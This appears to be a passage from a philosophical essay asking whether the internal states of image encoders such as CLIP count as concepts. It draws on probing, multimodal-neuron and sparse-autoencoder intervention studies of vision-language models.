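A network can pass the third test and fail this one. For example, two units might both be 1 for horizontal layouts and −1 for vertical ones, with the probe using the first unit and the layer that outputs the name using the second. Setting the first unit to zero would then ruin the probe but leave the name unchanged. The same thing could happen on a larger scale if the network represents "dax" as a whole, separately from "oval" and "horizontal", and uses that representation to produce the name. It would then recognise the parts without combining them.

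Lovering and Pavlick left open whether the fault lay in the networks or in the method of erasing, which removes only what a flat boundary can separate. They also considered whether the parts come together layer by layer. The networks recognised a drawing's properties in earlier layers than its name. If the name depended on the properties, mistakes about the properties should predict mistakes about the name, but they did not until the last layer.

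Later experiments by Lepori and colleagues make the failure seem less conclusive, because changing CLIP's internal representation of an object's shape or colour did change its answer. They searched for the parts of the activations that had this effect, which is more likely to succeed than erasing whatever a probe relies on. But the task was different, and the effect was weaker in networks other than CLIP and DINOv2. There is reasonable evidence that a plain ImageNet classifier's activations contain reusable parts, but little evidence that the classifier uses them as parts.

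### Units that respond to pictures and words

The networks discussed so far work alone or with a small added layer. Many image encoders now provide input to larger systems that use language. CLIP is an intermediate case because it pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, and the two are trained to produce similar activations for a photograph and its caption.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes what individual units in CLIP's image encoder respond to. One unit near the encoder's output responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and to an image of the word "spider". Neuroscientists had found a similar cell in a human brain, which responded to photographs and sketches of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name. The paper contrasts both with a unit in the older classifier InceptionV1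 that responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them.

A drawing of a spider and the word "spider" look nothing alike, so no shared shape or texture can explain the unit's response to both. That makes it a better candidate for a concept than any unit in a plain classifier. But spiders and Spider-Man are linked only by association, and someone with the concept of a spider knows that one is an animal and the other a man in a costume. Responding to words also causes mistakes, because CLIP can label an object with the wrong name when that name is written on it. A person who saw a crane with "ostrich" written on its side would understand that the word was wrong. These units show a more abstract kind of recognition but not reasoning, since the encoder on its own does nothing further with their responses.

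### When a language model uses the encoder

In a vision-language model, an image encoder passes its activations to a language model, which can then answer questions about the picture. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VisualScratchpad*, examined how the encoder's states affect the answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image encoder to get a dictionary of 32,768 items. To find the items that mattered for a particular word of an answer, they gave more weight to the parts of the picture the language model used to produce that word. They then set items to zero to see whether the answer changed. Setting the items for one topic to zero removed that topic from a caption and left the rest intact.

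Researchers describe three errors or oddities in LLaVA-Next, a fairly small model from 2024. In the first, the picture showed a cup on a gloved hand, but the model answered that the cup was on a surface. The encoder's items for gloves were active, and the language model was drawing on the right part of the picture. When the researchers asked whether the cup was on a surface or on a hand with a mitten, the model answered correctly. In the second, the model described an elderly person with a walking frame as sitting. Items for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and removing them changed the answer to "standing". The third picture was the well-known drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit. The model described a duck, although items for rabbits were also active. When the researchers removed the duck items and strengthened the rabbit ones, it described a rabbit.

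These are only three selected cases, and the method does not trace the encoder's activations through the language model. The cases do show that an encoder's state can affect a larger system's output, and that a state can be present without affecting that output. So a probe that finds "glove" in an encoder does not show that the whole system will use that information.

### Where the concept is

One could conclude that the encoder's ostrich state becomes a concept when engineers connect it to a language model. The state can then help answer whether the bird has feathers, can fly, or is taller than the person next to it, rather than only raise one score. In Boge's terms, it now plays the role of a concept in many more tasks. It also has something close to Shea's interface, because a system that handles inferences can use it. The researchers' interventions on the duck and the rabbit suggest that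 such states help cause the answers.

A state could become a concept without itself changing, because things often gain a function from what surrounds them. A piece of metal becomes a key when a locksmith makes a lock to fit it. If the content of a state depends on what uses it, as Millikan thinks, then what the state is connected to should matter.

The other view is that only the whole system has the concept, and that the encoder supplies its visual input. An experiment described in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) supports this. The researchers used a single linear layer to connect an encoder trained only on images to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, and kept the encoder fixed. Units inside the language model then turned visual information into related words. One unit responded most to images of water and made words such as "swim" and "fishes"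 more likely. Changing such units could remove the corresponding thing from a caption. The language model had learned how "water" connects with "swim" before it had any access to images, so that connection did not come from the encoder.

The mistake about the glove supports the same conclusion. The glove affected the answer to one question but not the other, although both were about the same picture. If having a concept means being able to connect gloves with hands, the system's ability to do so depended on the wording of the question, which the encoder never receives.

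The strongest reason to prefer the second view is that Camp requires concepts to be stimulus-independent, and the encoder's state is available only while there is a picture. If someone asks a vision-language model whether ostriches can swim and supplies no picture, the language model can answer, but the encoder's ostrich state plays no part. Block would probably call that state perception that supplies a thought, since what people see also enters into their reasoning without thereby becoming a concept. Someone with a less demanding definition of a concept can still count the encoder's state as one while the system is using it. But a plain classifier with an identical encoder would not have that concept, because nothing in it could use the state to answer a question about ostriches.
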